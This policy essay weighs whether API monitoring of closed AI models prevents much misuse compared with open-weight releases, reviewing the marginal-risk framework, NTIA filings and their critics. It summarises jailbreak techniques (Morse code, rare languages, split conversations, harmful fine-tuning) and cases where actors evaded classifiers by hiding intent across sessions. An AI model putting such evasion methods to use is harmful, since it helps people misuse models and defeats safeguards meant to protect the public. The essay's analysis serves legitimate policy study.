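# How open-model advocates and academics question the value of API monitoring

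## What API monitoring does and what open weights give up

An API, or application programming interface, lets a user's software send requests to an AI model running on a company's servers. In API monitoring, that company inspects requests, outputs and accounts to find and stop misuse. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic offer their most capable models only through apps and APIs, so they can watch for abuse and cut off the abuser. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download, as Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek have done, can't monitor the copies or cut off the people using them. In 2024 a group of academics and supporters of open models argued that this difference matters only to the extent that it creates marginal risk, meaning harm beyond what closed models and older tools already allow.

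### Weights and access

An AI model is stored as a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, which determine what the model produces from a given input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model with suitable software and enough computing power.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places AI models on a scale by how much access their developers give. Google kept Flamingo entirely to itself. Midjourney lets the public use its image generator through an app, and Anthropic lets outside programmers send requests to its Claude models through an API. Some APIs also allow fine-tuning, further training on the customer's own examples, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. All of these are closed models. Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download the weights. Most developers of open-weight models withhold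 the training code and data, although people often call these models "open source".

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), the central paper in the marginal-risk argument, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues also separate open models from closed ones by whether the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights. They call this division "reductive, but useful", since many of the risks people raise begin when the developer gives up that control.

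### What a provider can do

A provider's first safeguard is in the model itself. Before launch, the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, partly by rewarding answers that human raters prefer and partly by exposing it to known attacks until it handles them properly. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to help with a harmful request despite this training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several methods, such as writing the request in Morse code, using a language that was scarce in the training data, or opening with invented examples of a model complying. Another method is to split the task across conversations. For example, an attacker might ask in one how to reach the ignition switch of an older car and in another which wires have to touch, without mentioning theft in either. Many current models resist most of these tricks, but attackers keep finding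 new ones, and one crowd-sourced effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks.

Filters work outside the model. An input filter checks the request before the model answers it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. They stop a good deal of misuse, but they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them.

The provider can also log requests, outputs and account details, and search the log. This is monitoring in the strict sense, though the debate often blurs it with refusal. A refusal is the model's response to the text it is given, while monitoring can cover weeks of traffic across many accounts. A jailbreak that gets past the refusal is still in the log, so a filter, a second AI model or a human investigator may find the strange prompt and the account that sent it. In the car example, someone who can see both conversations has a chance of connecting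 them. But some misuse looks ordinary in all the data the provider has, and enforcement sometimes catches safety researchers whose work resembles abuse.

After detecting misuse, a provider can investigate it and ban the accounts involved. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, with one instance of the model writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. Investigators looking into suspected weapons work found the activity, banned the accounts and passed information to government and industry partners. By then the group had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without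 success, and had built an offline simulation toolkit that did not depend on Claude.

In a second case, in May 2026, a classifier trained to recognise dangerous biology blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, to study how it could spread more easily and evade immunity. The block led Anthropic to investigate, and it found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer its models. The platform disguised its location and used a zero data retention service, which does not keep the content of requests. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator was back within days.

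That case shows that monitoring requires someone to keep records. Anthropic says it needs data retention, among other things, to offer advanced biology capabilities safely. Many customers have legitimate reasons for wanting no records, which is why services that keep none exist.

Last, the provider can change or withdraw the model. Because every user depends on the provider's servers, the provider can fix the model for all of them at once. Alongside its weapons investigations, Anthropic launched new classifiers to detect and block work on high-yield explosives and weapons. Safeguards can still differ between models on the same service. A researcher planning bird flu experiments used only Anthropic's weaker models, which had lighter safeguards, because classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. However, Kapoor and colleagues point out that when companies withdraw closed models, scientists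 can no longer repeat experiments that used them.

### What remains after a download

Some safeguards remain when a developer publishes a model's weights. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but a user can undo much of the safety training by fine-tuning the model on a small number of harmful examples, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). This account has some credibility because Z.AI, an open-weight developer, co-wrote it with Concordia AI, a safety organisation. A developer can also publish filters with the weights, which help honest users avoid accidents, but any user can leave them off. Logs, investigations and bans depend on who operates the machines that run the model.

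Kapoor and colleagues write that an open-weight model can run on the user's own hardware, on a general cloud service, or through a company that specialises in hosting models. The developer does not see the requests by default in any of these cases.

Local use is the most private. A user typically downloads the weights from Hugging Face, a website that hosts model files, and runs them with software such as llama.cpp. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) describes how heavily this route depends on Hugging Face for finding, converting and loading models. The site therefore has some influence over what people download, but their requests to the model stay on their own machines. In one of Anthropic's weapons cases, a China-based actor building software to plan attacks on air defences used both Claude and a self-hosted model on an internal network. Anthropic could ban the Claude accounts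 but had no way to block access to the self-hosted model.

Hardware does limit who can use the largest open-weight models, which need substantial computing power and expertise. Tse and colleagues conclude that at the frontier, the danger of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Others have to use a smaller model or rent machines.

A customer can install an open-weight model on machines rented from a general cloud service, such as Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. The cloud company knows who pays the bill and how much computing the customer uses, but it may not be able to read the requests sent to the model. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) says that when the cloud company itself serves the model, an automated system could keep and inspect logs only when a precise detector flags them. When customers run their own model on rented hardware, the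 paper says, inspecting content might have to wait for advances in confidential computing, which protects data even while a machine is processing it. The cloud company could instead look for unusual patterns in computing use, but it is uncertain whether misuse would stand out.

*Beyond Training* (2026) notes that monitoring each query intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring a developer's training runs does not. It also warns that rules aimed only at the largest cloud companies would not cover open-weight use elsewhere.

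Dedicated hosts, such as Together and Amazon Bedrock, run open-weight models and sell access through an API. Production users often use open-weight models this way, as Li, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* Such a host is in much the same position as the provider of a closed model, because it knows which model each customer uses. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with these hosts. Each host decides how much to look at. According to AWS's documentation, *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Bedrock detects abuse automatically but stores or reviews inputs and outputs only in certain circumstances, which vary by model. A host can close the account of a customer it bans, but the weights remain available to download.

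### Release is permanent

A developer that regrets publishing a model can stop offering it and ask Hugging Face or the code-hosting site GitHub to take it down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers removal a significant barrier to casual malicious users. Someone more determined can find a copy that another user has saved or posted elsewhere, including on peer-to-peer networks, which have no central site that could remove it. Tse and colleagues note that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot reverse the release.

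If researchers find a flaw in an open-weight model, the developer can publish a corrected version, but it protects only those who choose to install it. Once a skilled team has removed a model's refusals and uploaded the result, people with no technical ability can download it, and the original developer may never find out. According to Tse and colleagues, developers who release weights can no longer monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source.

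Developers of open-weight models are left with indirect options. They can embed watermarks or fingerprints that help identify models derived from theirs, though users can remove these with some effort. They can study abuse of comparable closed models and guess that their own are being misused in similar ways. They can also delay releasing the weights. Z.AI, citing dual-use risks, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in 2026. Vetted security partners tested it first, broader access and an API followed, and the company published the full weights only after it had completed its safety evaluations. A staged release gives a developer time to learn from use it can still observe, but it does not make publishing the weights any more reversible. Copies also cross borders freely, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight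 models as a shared international interest.

### The case for monitoring, as put to the US government

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 brought the question before the US government. Section 4.6 told the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public on powerful models with widely available weights and to report to the president. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, took on the work. In its February 2024 request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA raised the possibility that a lack of monitoring would worsen existing problems such as mass disinformation and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which includes fabricated sexual images of real people. It also asked whether access through an API carries more or less risk than running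 a model locally. NTIA received 332 written comments, including some from defenders of open models and some from organisations that considered the loss of monitoring serious.

In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Withers (2024) of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote that providers can filter harmful queries, restrict outputs, monitor for misuse and revoke access when users reach a model through a web interface or an API. Once the weights can be downloaded, he wrote, these safeguards are generally easy to remove. Safety fine-tuning offers little protection, because it has largely failed to remove the underlying capabilities and users can reverse it at low cost.

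Withers particularly stressed that new techniques and tools keep revealing what a model can do long after its release, and that a developer cannot recall the weights if it then learns of a dangerous ability. He granted that many users have legitimate reasons to prefer a model nobody can monitor, such as keeping their data away from third parties, but argued that the same freedom is especially useful to bad actors and adversaries of the United States.

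The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation concerned with AI systems more capable than humans, argued in 2024 that monitoring can reduce the risks of current and near-future models. It wrote that monitoring should cover users' queries, the model's outputs and any fine-tuning. Other AI systems could do the checking automatically, which would reduce the loss of privacy. None of this is feasible if users can run the model themselves. MIRI therefore answered the NTIA's question about forms of access by saying that the form has "little bearing on risk" once weights are widely available, because a careful API offers no protection against someone who has the weights. It mentioned research on models that run only on particular hardware and on models that resist fine-tuning for specified tasks. Without something like this, it thought there was probably no way to regain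 control.

MIRI conceded in its filing that attackers may well find jailbreaks more easily than owners can prevent them, and that a provider can hardly be confident that its monitoring catches everything. It thought the models of 2024 were probably not catastrophically dangerous, because they lacked the capability, and it counted the value of open access for safety research as a reason to make them more open. But it worried about the precedent for later and stronger systems, and wanted developers to release the weights of those systems only if they could be confident that no significant harm would follow.

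## How the marginal-risk framework works and what it found

Sayash Kapoor of Princeton and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford led a group of 25 authors on a paper dated February 27, 2024, the same month the NTIA asked for comments. About half the authors worked at universities. Others came from think tanks and civil-society groups, or from organisations with a stake in open release, such as Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and the Open Source Initiative. The group wanted to know why researchers disagreed so sharply about the dangers of open models, and concluded that earlier studies had examined different parts of the problem under different assumptions.

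### Marginal risk in six steps

The authors define marginal risk as the additional harm from intentional misuse, compared with closed models or older technologies such as web search. The definition excludes accidents, and the authors also set aside scenarios in which an AI system takes over.

The comparison matters in biology because open language models can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information is on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from January 2024, one from RAND and one from OpenAI, which found that language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. They add that information may not be the main obstacle to such an attack.

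To make these comparisons systematic, they adapted a method from computer security called threat modelling. It has six steps:

1. Threat identification. The analyst names the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that person is. A lone hacker and a state agency have different methods and resources.
2. Existing risk. How much of this harm happens already, without open models?
3. Existing defences. These include technical measures such as spam filters and legal ones such as laws against distributing child sexual abuse material.
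4. Evidence of marginal risk. Given the existing risks and defences, the analyst looks for what open models add.
5. Ease of defence. Defenders can adapt to a new threat, sometimes with the help of open models, so the analyst has to anticipate how they will respond.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions. The analyst states what the conclusion depends on, such as how fast models will improve or how quickly attackers will adopt them.

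Spear phishing, in which a criminal sends an email tailored to its victim, is one example. A study might show that an open model writes convincing emails at almost no cost. That alone would not show marginal risk, because email services and operating systems already filter out many fraudulent messages, whether a person or a machine wrote them. The study would also need evidence that the new emails get past those filters or reach more victims.

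In discussing evidence of marginal risk, the authors allow comparisons with other baselines, including hypothetical ones such as releasing the same model only through an API. That comparison requires examining the API's defences. The authors warn against assuming that "closed releases are intrinsically more safe". As evidence that API safeguards can fail, they cite Qi and colleagues (2023), who found that customers could weaken a closed model's safety training by fine-tuning it.

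Under the marginal-risk framework, the value of monitoring is an empirical question. Suppose an API's safeguards stop nine out of ten people who try to use a model for some crime. Publishing the weights would give those nine people the help they wanted, although some would have found another tool. If the safeguards stop only one person in ten, publishing the weights makes much less difference.

### The seven studies

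Kapoor and colleagues then applied the six steps to existing research. They chose one study for each of seven kinds of misuse: spear phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. For each study they judged whether the researchers had addressed each step clearly, partly or not at all. They found the analysis incomplete in six of the seven.

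They found those six studies insufficient on their own to show that open models increase the risk to society, but did not call them wrong. The standard was demanding, because the review could include studies that had not set out to compare open models with anything.

In the biosecurity study, Gopal and colleagues (2023) examined whether releasing the weights of future language models would give many people access to pandemic agents. The reviewers credited the study with identifying a clear threat, which was untrained people obtaining and creating a dangerous pathogen. But it did not analyse how such people could attempt this without AI, or compare the model's answers with what they could find online. It left out some existing defences, such as controls on raw materials and benchtop DNA synthesisers. It also discussed the safeguards of closed models without examining how often users get around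 them by jailbreaking or fine-tuning, so a reader can't tell how much of the danger comes from openness rather than from language models in general.

Musser's 2023 study of disinformation addressed monitoring more directly. It estimated how much money propagandists would save by using language models, and compared the cost of avoiding detection on a closed model with the cost of using an open one. The reviewers credited Musser for this analysis and for stating assumptions clearly. But they objected that writing posts is probably a small part of the expense, because a propagandist also has to maintain fake accounts and keep social media companies from removing them. Escaping the AI provider's monitoring could therefore save money on text without producing much more influence.

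Only the study of child sexual abuse material, by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff (2023), addressed all six steps, and it found that open models had made the problem worse. As a baseline, the researchers found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the material on the forums they examined. They described existing laws and moderation systems, presented evidence that most of the generated material came from the Stable Diffusion family of open image models, and explained how users had disabled the watermarking. They also identified specific harms, including new abuse images of past victims and extra work for police trying to find real children in danger.

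The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published almost a year after the review, found that most research still did not evaluate the marginal risk of open models.

### Two cases with different answers

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases themselves. The first was automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software. Attackers did this long before language models, using free kits such as Metasploit and "fuzzing" tools that feed a program unexpected inputs until it fails. Defenders use the same tools to find and fix flaws first. They also build systems in layers, so that one flaw does not expose everything, and pay outsiders to report bugs.

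The authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated this work with open models. They accepted that providers can monitor closed models better than open ones, but doubted that monitoring would reliably identify this misuse, because programmers also routinely look for flaws in code. To illustrate, they asked ChatGPT, a closed model, and Llama 2, an open one, what vulnerabilities there were in code containing a real flaw from 2023. The code copied data into a block of memory without checking that it would fit, a mistake called a buffer overflow. Both models spotted it. The question didn't show whether the person asking wanted to repair the software or attack it.

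One snippet of code doesn't prove that the two models were equally skilled, and a provider that keeps logs can examine more than a single question. But the example does show why filtering requests one at a time would be difficult.

The authors rated the marginal risk low and expected AI to help defenders at least as much as attackers. Google was already using language models to extend fuzzing and explain malicious files, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. But the rating assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Models have become far better at cybersecurity work since 2024, so the low rating can't be assumed to still hold.

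The framework gave a very different result for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). People had used Photoshop to make fake sexual images for years, and one bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with older face-swapping methods. But open image models could be fine-tuned to depict a particular person, and once someone shared the fine-tuned model, people with no expertise could use it. Developers could enforce restrictions on closed image generators, but users easily got around those on open ones. The authors pointed to several real incidents with identifiable victims.

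They called this marginal risk considerable and thought it would be hard to defend against, because many image models run on a phone or laptop and stopping their spread was generally not feasible. They did see a case for acting against models tailored to make NCII and against websites that distribute it, although encrypted and anonymous channels would limit the effect.

The two cases show that the authors always saw some value in monitoring. Giving up control over a model does measurable damage when providers can recognise misuse and users lack an equally good substitute. The authors expect the loss to be small when the misuse looks like ordinary work and attackers already have other tools.

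### The moving baseline

The NCII case also points to a difficulty with the method, which is that accurate comparisons with different baselines can lead to opposite decisions. The risk is considerable compared with a world without open image models. But in 2024 anyone could already download Stable Diffusion, so one more similar model would have added little. Kapoor and colleagues themselves observe that people will keep misusing models already released, whatever safeguards later ones have.

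*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* names two baselines for measuring marginal risk. A pre-AI baseline holds technology at a fixed point, such as 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises with every release. Each new model may then look acceptable compared with the last one, even as the total risk grows beyond what anyone would have accepted at the start. The paper also reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they meant.

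OpenAI's release of its gpt-oss models in August 2025 is an example. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested the larger model on practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. It scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model and about the same as open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. By that comparison the release added little, but the best models on the test scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, and anyone can download gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models and released it. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, which criticizes this reasoning, calls the standard "a moving target" and notes that the company applied it without external oversight.

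David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, puts the objection more bluntly in *marginal risk is bs*, an essay about frontier developers in general. He argues that a developer can reduce its marginal risk at each step by taking smaller steps at the same pace. If ten companies each add 1% to the risk in a month, the total rises by 10%, although no single company has added much. He compares these companies to a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic, and argues that learning another laboratory is just as careless would not make its own conduct acceptable.

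Krueger also argued that with so few frontier developers, each one's marginal risk must be a sizeable share of the total. A reader replied with a simple model in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, the first to succeed determines the outcome, and there is a 10% chance that its system is safe. The probability of catastrophe is (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9, or 89.28%. With two developers it is (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9, or 86.4%, so the third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points. Krueger agreed that his estimate had been too simple, but the example supports his larger complaint, because each developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk even when the probability of catastrophe was almost 90%.

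Closed-model companies also use this reasoning. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework allowed it to reduce its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones, as long as overall risk did not meaningfully increase and OpenAI's protections stayed stronger than the rival's. Microsoft's framework counted available open-weight models among the existing tools. An open release could therefore weaken the case for safeguards on closed models, and the least careful developer could set the standard for the rest.

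Williams and colleagues still consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, but they question the claim that one dangerous model already being available makes another harmless. For misuse, that claim holds only if bad actors know about the first model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. The researchers doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can be more useful together. Switching from a closed model to an open one may be especially hard, since the user may have to find computing power and get the model running.

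The original framework partly answers this objection. Kapoor and colleagues describe existing risk and existing defences as those "absent open foundation models". Applied literally, this excludes every earlier open release from the baseline, so earlier releases can't be used to justify later ones. They also allow other baselines and ask analysts to state their assumptions. The objection therefore applies more to how companies have used the idea than to the 2024 text, though the text doesn't require anyone to add up the risk across releases.

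The moving baseline also helps a developer estimate the effect of withholding one model, since ignoring the models already available would exaggerate what the developer could prevent. It does not show whether the total risk is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favours marginal risk for existing dangers such as cyberattacks, but recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. It also warns that if companies count their competitors' expected models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

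Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the US aviation regulator, not individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. This limit does not change with what competitors do. AI has no equivalent limit, and researchers have not settled how to combine risks as different as cyberattacks and loss of privacy into one total.

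### Unknown risks and the burden of proof

Kapoor and colleagues concede that their framework covers only known kinds of misuse, not "unknown unknowns". They also say it is not a complete framework for release decisions, because it gives no way to weigh marginal risks against benefits and does not count the downsides of keeping a model closed.

These gaps matter more because release is permanent and, as Withers warned the NTIA, people keep discovering what a model can do after it is released. The framework covers how defences will adapt and how certain the analyst is, but it includes no threshold for how much uncertainty should delay a release.

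Kapoor and colleagues recommend that governments consider further intervention only once research has reduced the uncertainty, and only if the marginal risk turns out to be significant. They also want policies that burden open developers to have sufficient justification, so their default is openness while the evidence is thin. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) instead proposes that rigorous risk assessment should determine how openly a developer may release an advanced model.

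The review of seven studies can't settle whether open models add harm. A lack of evidence for added harm doesn't show that there is none, and the authors did not claim that it does. Release decisions should depend on the consequences of a mistake. Waiting too long to release a model loses some benefits to research and competition, but the developer can still correct that mistake by releasing it later. This is a strong reason for caution with a model that might help someone cause a pandemic, but a weak reason to hold back a small model whose abilities people can easily find elsewhere.

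Putting the burden of proof on developers is also a problem, because nobody can prove that an unknown risk does not exist. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases, in which a developer presents a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy, cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety.

### A version written with an open-weight developer

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in 2026 combines the marginal-risk comparison with some of its critics' concerns. Tse and colleagues cite the 2024 paper and accept its central point that an open-weight model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. They therefore recommend comparing each model with existing tools and closed models before release. A model that exceeds the closed frontier needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit.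 One that matches it needs standardised tests, and one well below it needs only lighter checks.

But they consider an open-weight model riskier than a closed one with the same dangerous ability, since no one provider controls it after release and misuse is more likely to go unstopped. They want the capability levels that trigger further evaluation to be "set more conservatively" for open weights, so that an open model can count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. They also want developers to test what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model by fine-tuning it.

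The authors acknowledge that the contrast with closed models is "less clean in practice", because customers can sometimes override a hosted model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. They also give some weight to the way open models can help defenders raise the limit of what society can absorb. A release crosses their threshold when the model's abilities, the people who might misuse it and the conditions of its use together exceed that limit.

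Tse and colleagues warn that, because the baseline moves, small increases in risk can compound across releases that each look acceptable. They ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. Their comparison with the closed frontier has the same weakness, because a model "well below" the frontier in 2028 could be more capable than anything available in 2026. The framework's red lines, for example in biological or cyber capability, provide some protection. Under the framework, a developer whose model crosses one should suspend the release regardless of what competitors offer.

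Tse and colleagues give no figure for how much lower the evaluation triggers should be. The figure would depend on how much misuse the safeguards on closed models prevent.

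## Why open-model advocates doubt that monitoring prevents much harm

How much harm monitoring prevents depends on how many people it stops and on what those people do next. The formula below is an illustration with invented numbers, and comes from none of the filings or studies in the debate:

Harm prevented = N × d × (1 − s) × h

N is the number of attempts at misuse, and d is the share that the provider blocks. Some blocked users turn to another tool for the same purpose, called a substitute, and s is the share of them who succeed with it. h is the average harm from each success. Suppose 100 people try to misuse a model and each success does one unit of harm.

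| Share blocked (d) | Blocked users who succeed elsewhere (s) | Harms prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% | 60 |
| 80% | 90% | 8 |
| 20% | 25% | 15 |

Monitoring is worth a lot in the first case. It is worth little in the second, where good substitutes exist, and not much more in the third, where most attempts get through.

The formula leaves out several things that would make monitoring more valuable. Publishing a model's weights may raise N, because some people will try things on their own computer that they would not risk on an account in their name. It may also raise h if users can fine-tune the model to give better help. Monitoring also deters some people from making an attempt at all, and its records help investigators after a successful attack. The formula also leaves out the burden on ordinary users, which would make monitoring less valuable.

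Supporters of open models didn't use this formula when they answered the NTIA's request for comment in 2024, but most of their arguments amount to claims that d is low, s is high, or there are better ways to reduce h. Many of them relied on the paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent filings would be. They also often wrote about "safeguards" without distinguishing monitoring from a model's trained refusals.

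### Misuse of closed models

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties nonprofit, made the most detailed case that safeguards on closed models fail. It cited an experiment by Qi and colleagues, who needed fewer than 100 harmful examples to undermine the safety training of both Llama 2, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's API. Even harmless training data made GPT-3.5 more likely to give harmful answers. Another team fine-tuned GPT-4 on 340 examples and defeated its safety training 95% of the time. A third team, without any fine-tuning, translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong and got past GPT-4's refusals 79% of the time by combining several languages. The nonprofit concluded that such fragile safeguards are a doubtful reason for treating open models differently from closed ones.

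These results come from 2023 models and mostly concern refusals. A 79% success rate against refusals doesn't mean that d was 21%, because the researchers measured whether the model answered, not whether the provider would have noticed the prompts and closed the account. A customer who fine-tunes a model through an API also has to upload the harmful examples to the provider.

The Center for Democracy & Technology also listed cases in which people had misused closed models. People made fake sexual images of Taylor Swift with a Microsoft tool that ran on OpenAI's DALL-E. Someone used ElevenLabs' voice generator to imitate President Biden in robocalls. Sexualised images of children turned up on Shutterstock, reportedly made with the site's own image generator.

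According to the filing, Microsoft then changed its filters to catch the misspellings that had let the Swift prompts through, ElevenLabs blocked the user behind the robocalls, and Shutterstock took the images down. The companies acted too late to prevent the original harm, but they could make the next attempt harder. The nonprofit accepted that nobody could have patched an open model or enforced rules on its use in this way, and called the difference "clearly relevant".

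Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, also argued that bad actors often weaponise proprietary models, citing a Microsoft report on hostile governments' use of ChatGPT. The Center for Democracy & Technology cited the same report, but to show that AI had so far given hackers only incremental help.

Microsoft and OpenAI could write that report because they were monitoring their models. No company can similarly observe what people do with open-weight models on their own machines. A count of known cases will therefore tend to make closed models look worse than they are compared with open ones. The report is also an example of how monitoring helps investigators, a benefit the formula omits.

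The AI Policy and Governance Working Group, a group of experts convened at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, took a more guarded position. Its *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2024) accepted that closed models make monitoring possible, but warned that there were "still many challenges to overcome" before anyone realised the benefits in practice. It also stated that rapid open release makes it harder to detect misuse and to hold the people responsible to account. The group's claim was that the benefit of monitoring was uncertain in 2024, which is easier to defend than a claim that it was low.

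### Telling misuse from ordinary work

Even a provider that sees every request has to decide which ones to block. In its filing, Hugging Face lists monitoring and limits on each user's requests among the benefits of an API, but argues that moderating content is difficult, that users can easily bypass blocks, and that false alarms shut out researchers acting in good faith. Hugging Face runs the largest site for sharing open models, so it has a commercial interest in open release.

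The company also set out when an open-weight model could be riskier than one behind an API. First, the model has to make some attack newly possible or cheaper, and the attackers have to be unable to build a suitable model themselves. Then three more conditions apply:

- The attack needs fine-tuning that the API does not allow.
- Software can easily recognise the malicious content as malicious.
- The safeguards hold up against basic evasion, such as jailbreaks.

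Hugging Face's example of hard-to-recognise content is computer code, as in the buffer-overflow test by Kapoor and colleagues. Its list is useful because Hugging Face concedes that monitoring can matter and gives conditions that researchers can check for each kind of misuse. But the list is too strict if every condition must hold, because a safeguard that fails half the time still has value. For example, with d at 0.5 and s at 0.25, the formula gives 37.5 harms prevented out of 100.

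The consumer-advocacy group Public Knowledge argued in *Comments of Public Knowledge* (Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips, 2024) that misuse of language models is hard to prevent because the models are so general. The developer of a program that patches security flaws can foresee that it might be used to exploit them, and can plan for that. A language model can be misused, much as email can, because it handles almost any kind of language well. The group concluded that for some misuses it is "simply not viable" to make developers or the companies deploying a model responsible for prevention, and that the law should pursue the people who do the harm.

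They suggested an alternative to monitoring users. Developers of open models could submit them for testing and certification before release, and would face lighter liability if the models passed. Developers who skipped the process would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable harms, which would give them a reason to be careful. However, the tests could only find dangers that the testers already knew to look for.

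### Substitutes

If a blocked user can get the same help elsewhere, blocking achieves little. Garcia and colleagues compared open models with Photoshop and with closed models as tools for disinformation. Trivedi and Meysenburg quoted the same comparison from a joint letter their institute had signed with Mozilla and dozens of other organisations and academics. They added that hostile states can train their own models and might distrust American ones.

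The Center for Democracy & Technology quoted a 1997 Justice Department report, which found that anyone could easily get detailed bomb-making instructions from books, underground publications and the internet. The Center argued that the RAND and OpenAI studies of January 2024 showed this was still true of biological weapons. But those studies tested the models of the time, and a reference book can't troubleshoot a failed experiment. People blocked from using a capable model may therefore find it harder to get the same help elsewhere than the comparison with a library suggests.

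The nonprofit's other substitutes were small specialised models. Evo, which generates DNA sequences, has only 7 billion parameters. Criminals built a hacking assistant called WormGPT on GPT-J, a small language model from 2021. Such models are hard to contain and may do a particular job as well as a much larger one.

But GPT-J was itself an open-weight model released by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI. So s has the same problem as the moving baseline. Each capable open release raises s, which makes monitoring less valuable for every closed provider, but a higher s can't show that the release was harmless.

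The value of s also differs between attackers. A state agency probably has other tools and the staff to use them, while an amateur who has just lost an account may give up.

### Musser's estimate for propaganda

Micah Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), the disinformation study that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed, quantified substitution. Musser, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, modelled a propagandist who can pay people either to write every post or to review a language model's drafts and discard the bad ones.

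The second method is cheaper if reviewing is much faster than writing. Suppose a person can check k drafts in the time it takes to write one post, and a share p of the drafts is usable. Each usable post then takes 1/(kp) as much labour as writing one, so the model saves money, ignoring its fees, when p is greater than 1/k. If k is 4, more than a quarter of the drafts must be usable. Musser also estimated the break-even point at about 25%, and a highly reliable model could cut the cost of content by up to 70%.

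Musser then added monitoring, which raises the propagandist's costs when a provider detects the operation and cuts it off. Musser found that monitoring could add very little to those costs once an open model was available, because a propagandist will put up with monitoring only while the closed model remains cheaper. As a made-up example, if a usable post costs $1.00 with a closed model and $1.20 with an open one, monitoring can add at most 20 cents before the propagandist switches.

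The study also found that even governments running many large campaigns a year were unlikely to save money by training their own model for propaganda. This weakens one of the advocates' arguments. Hugging Face told the NTIA that states don't need open-weight models because they would probably prefer to build their own, but by Musser's estimate using an existing model would usually be cheaper. The company also cited an article about this research to support its statement that language models are not always cheaper than human writers. That is true of unreliable models, but Musser's main result was that a model does not need to be very reliable to save money.

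These estimates are based on 2023 prices and models. The reasoning about switching still applies to propaganda text, because models that write fluent posts have been free to download for years and nobody can recall them. It applies less well to misuse where open models are clearly worse.

### Defences further downstream

Stopping people from getting an answer from a model is only one way to prevent harm. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI published a filing by 21 scholars writing in a personal capacity, including Kapoor, Bommasani and EleutherAI's Stella Biderman (Stanford HAI, 2024). They said that non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material are probably the most severe marginal risks of open models. Even for these, they suggested that the best places to intervene may be "downstream of model weights". They recommended strengthening the systems that attackers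 target and improving ways to trace how people use models.

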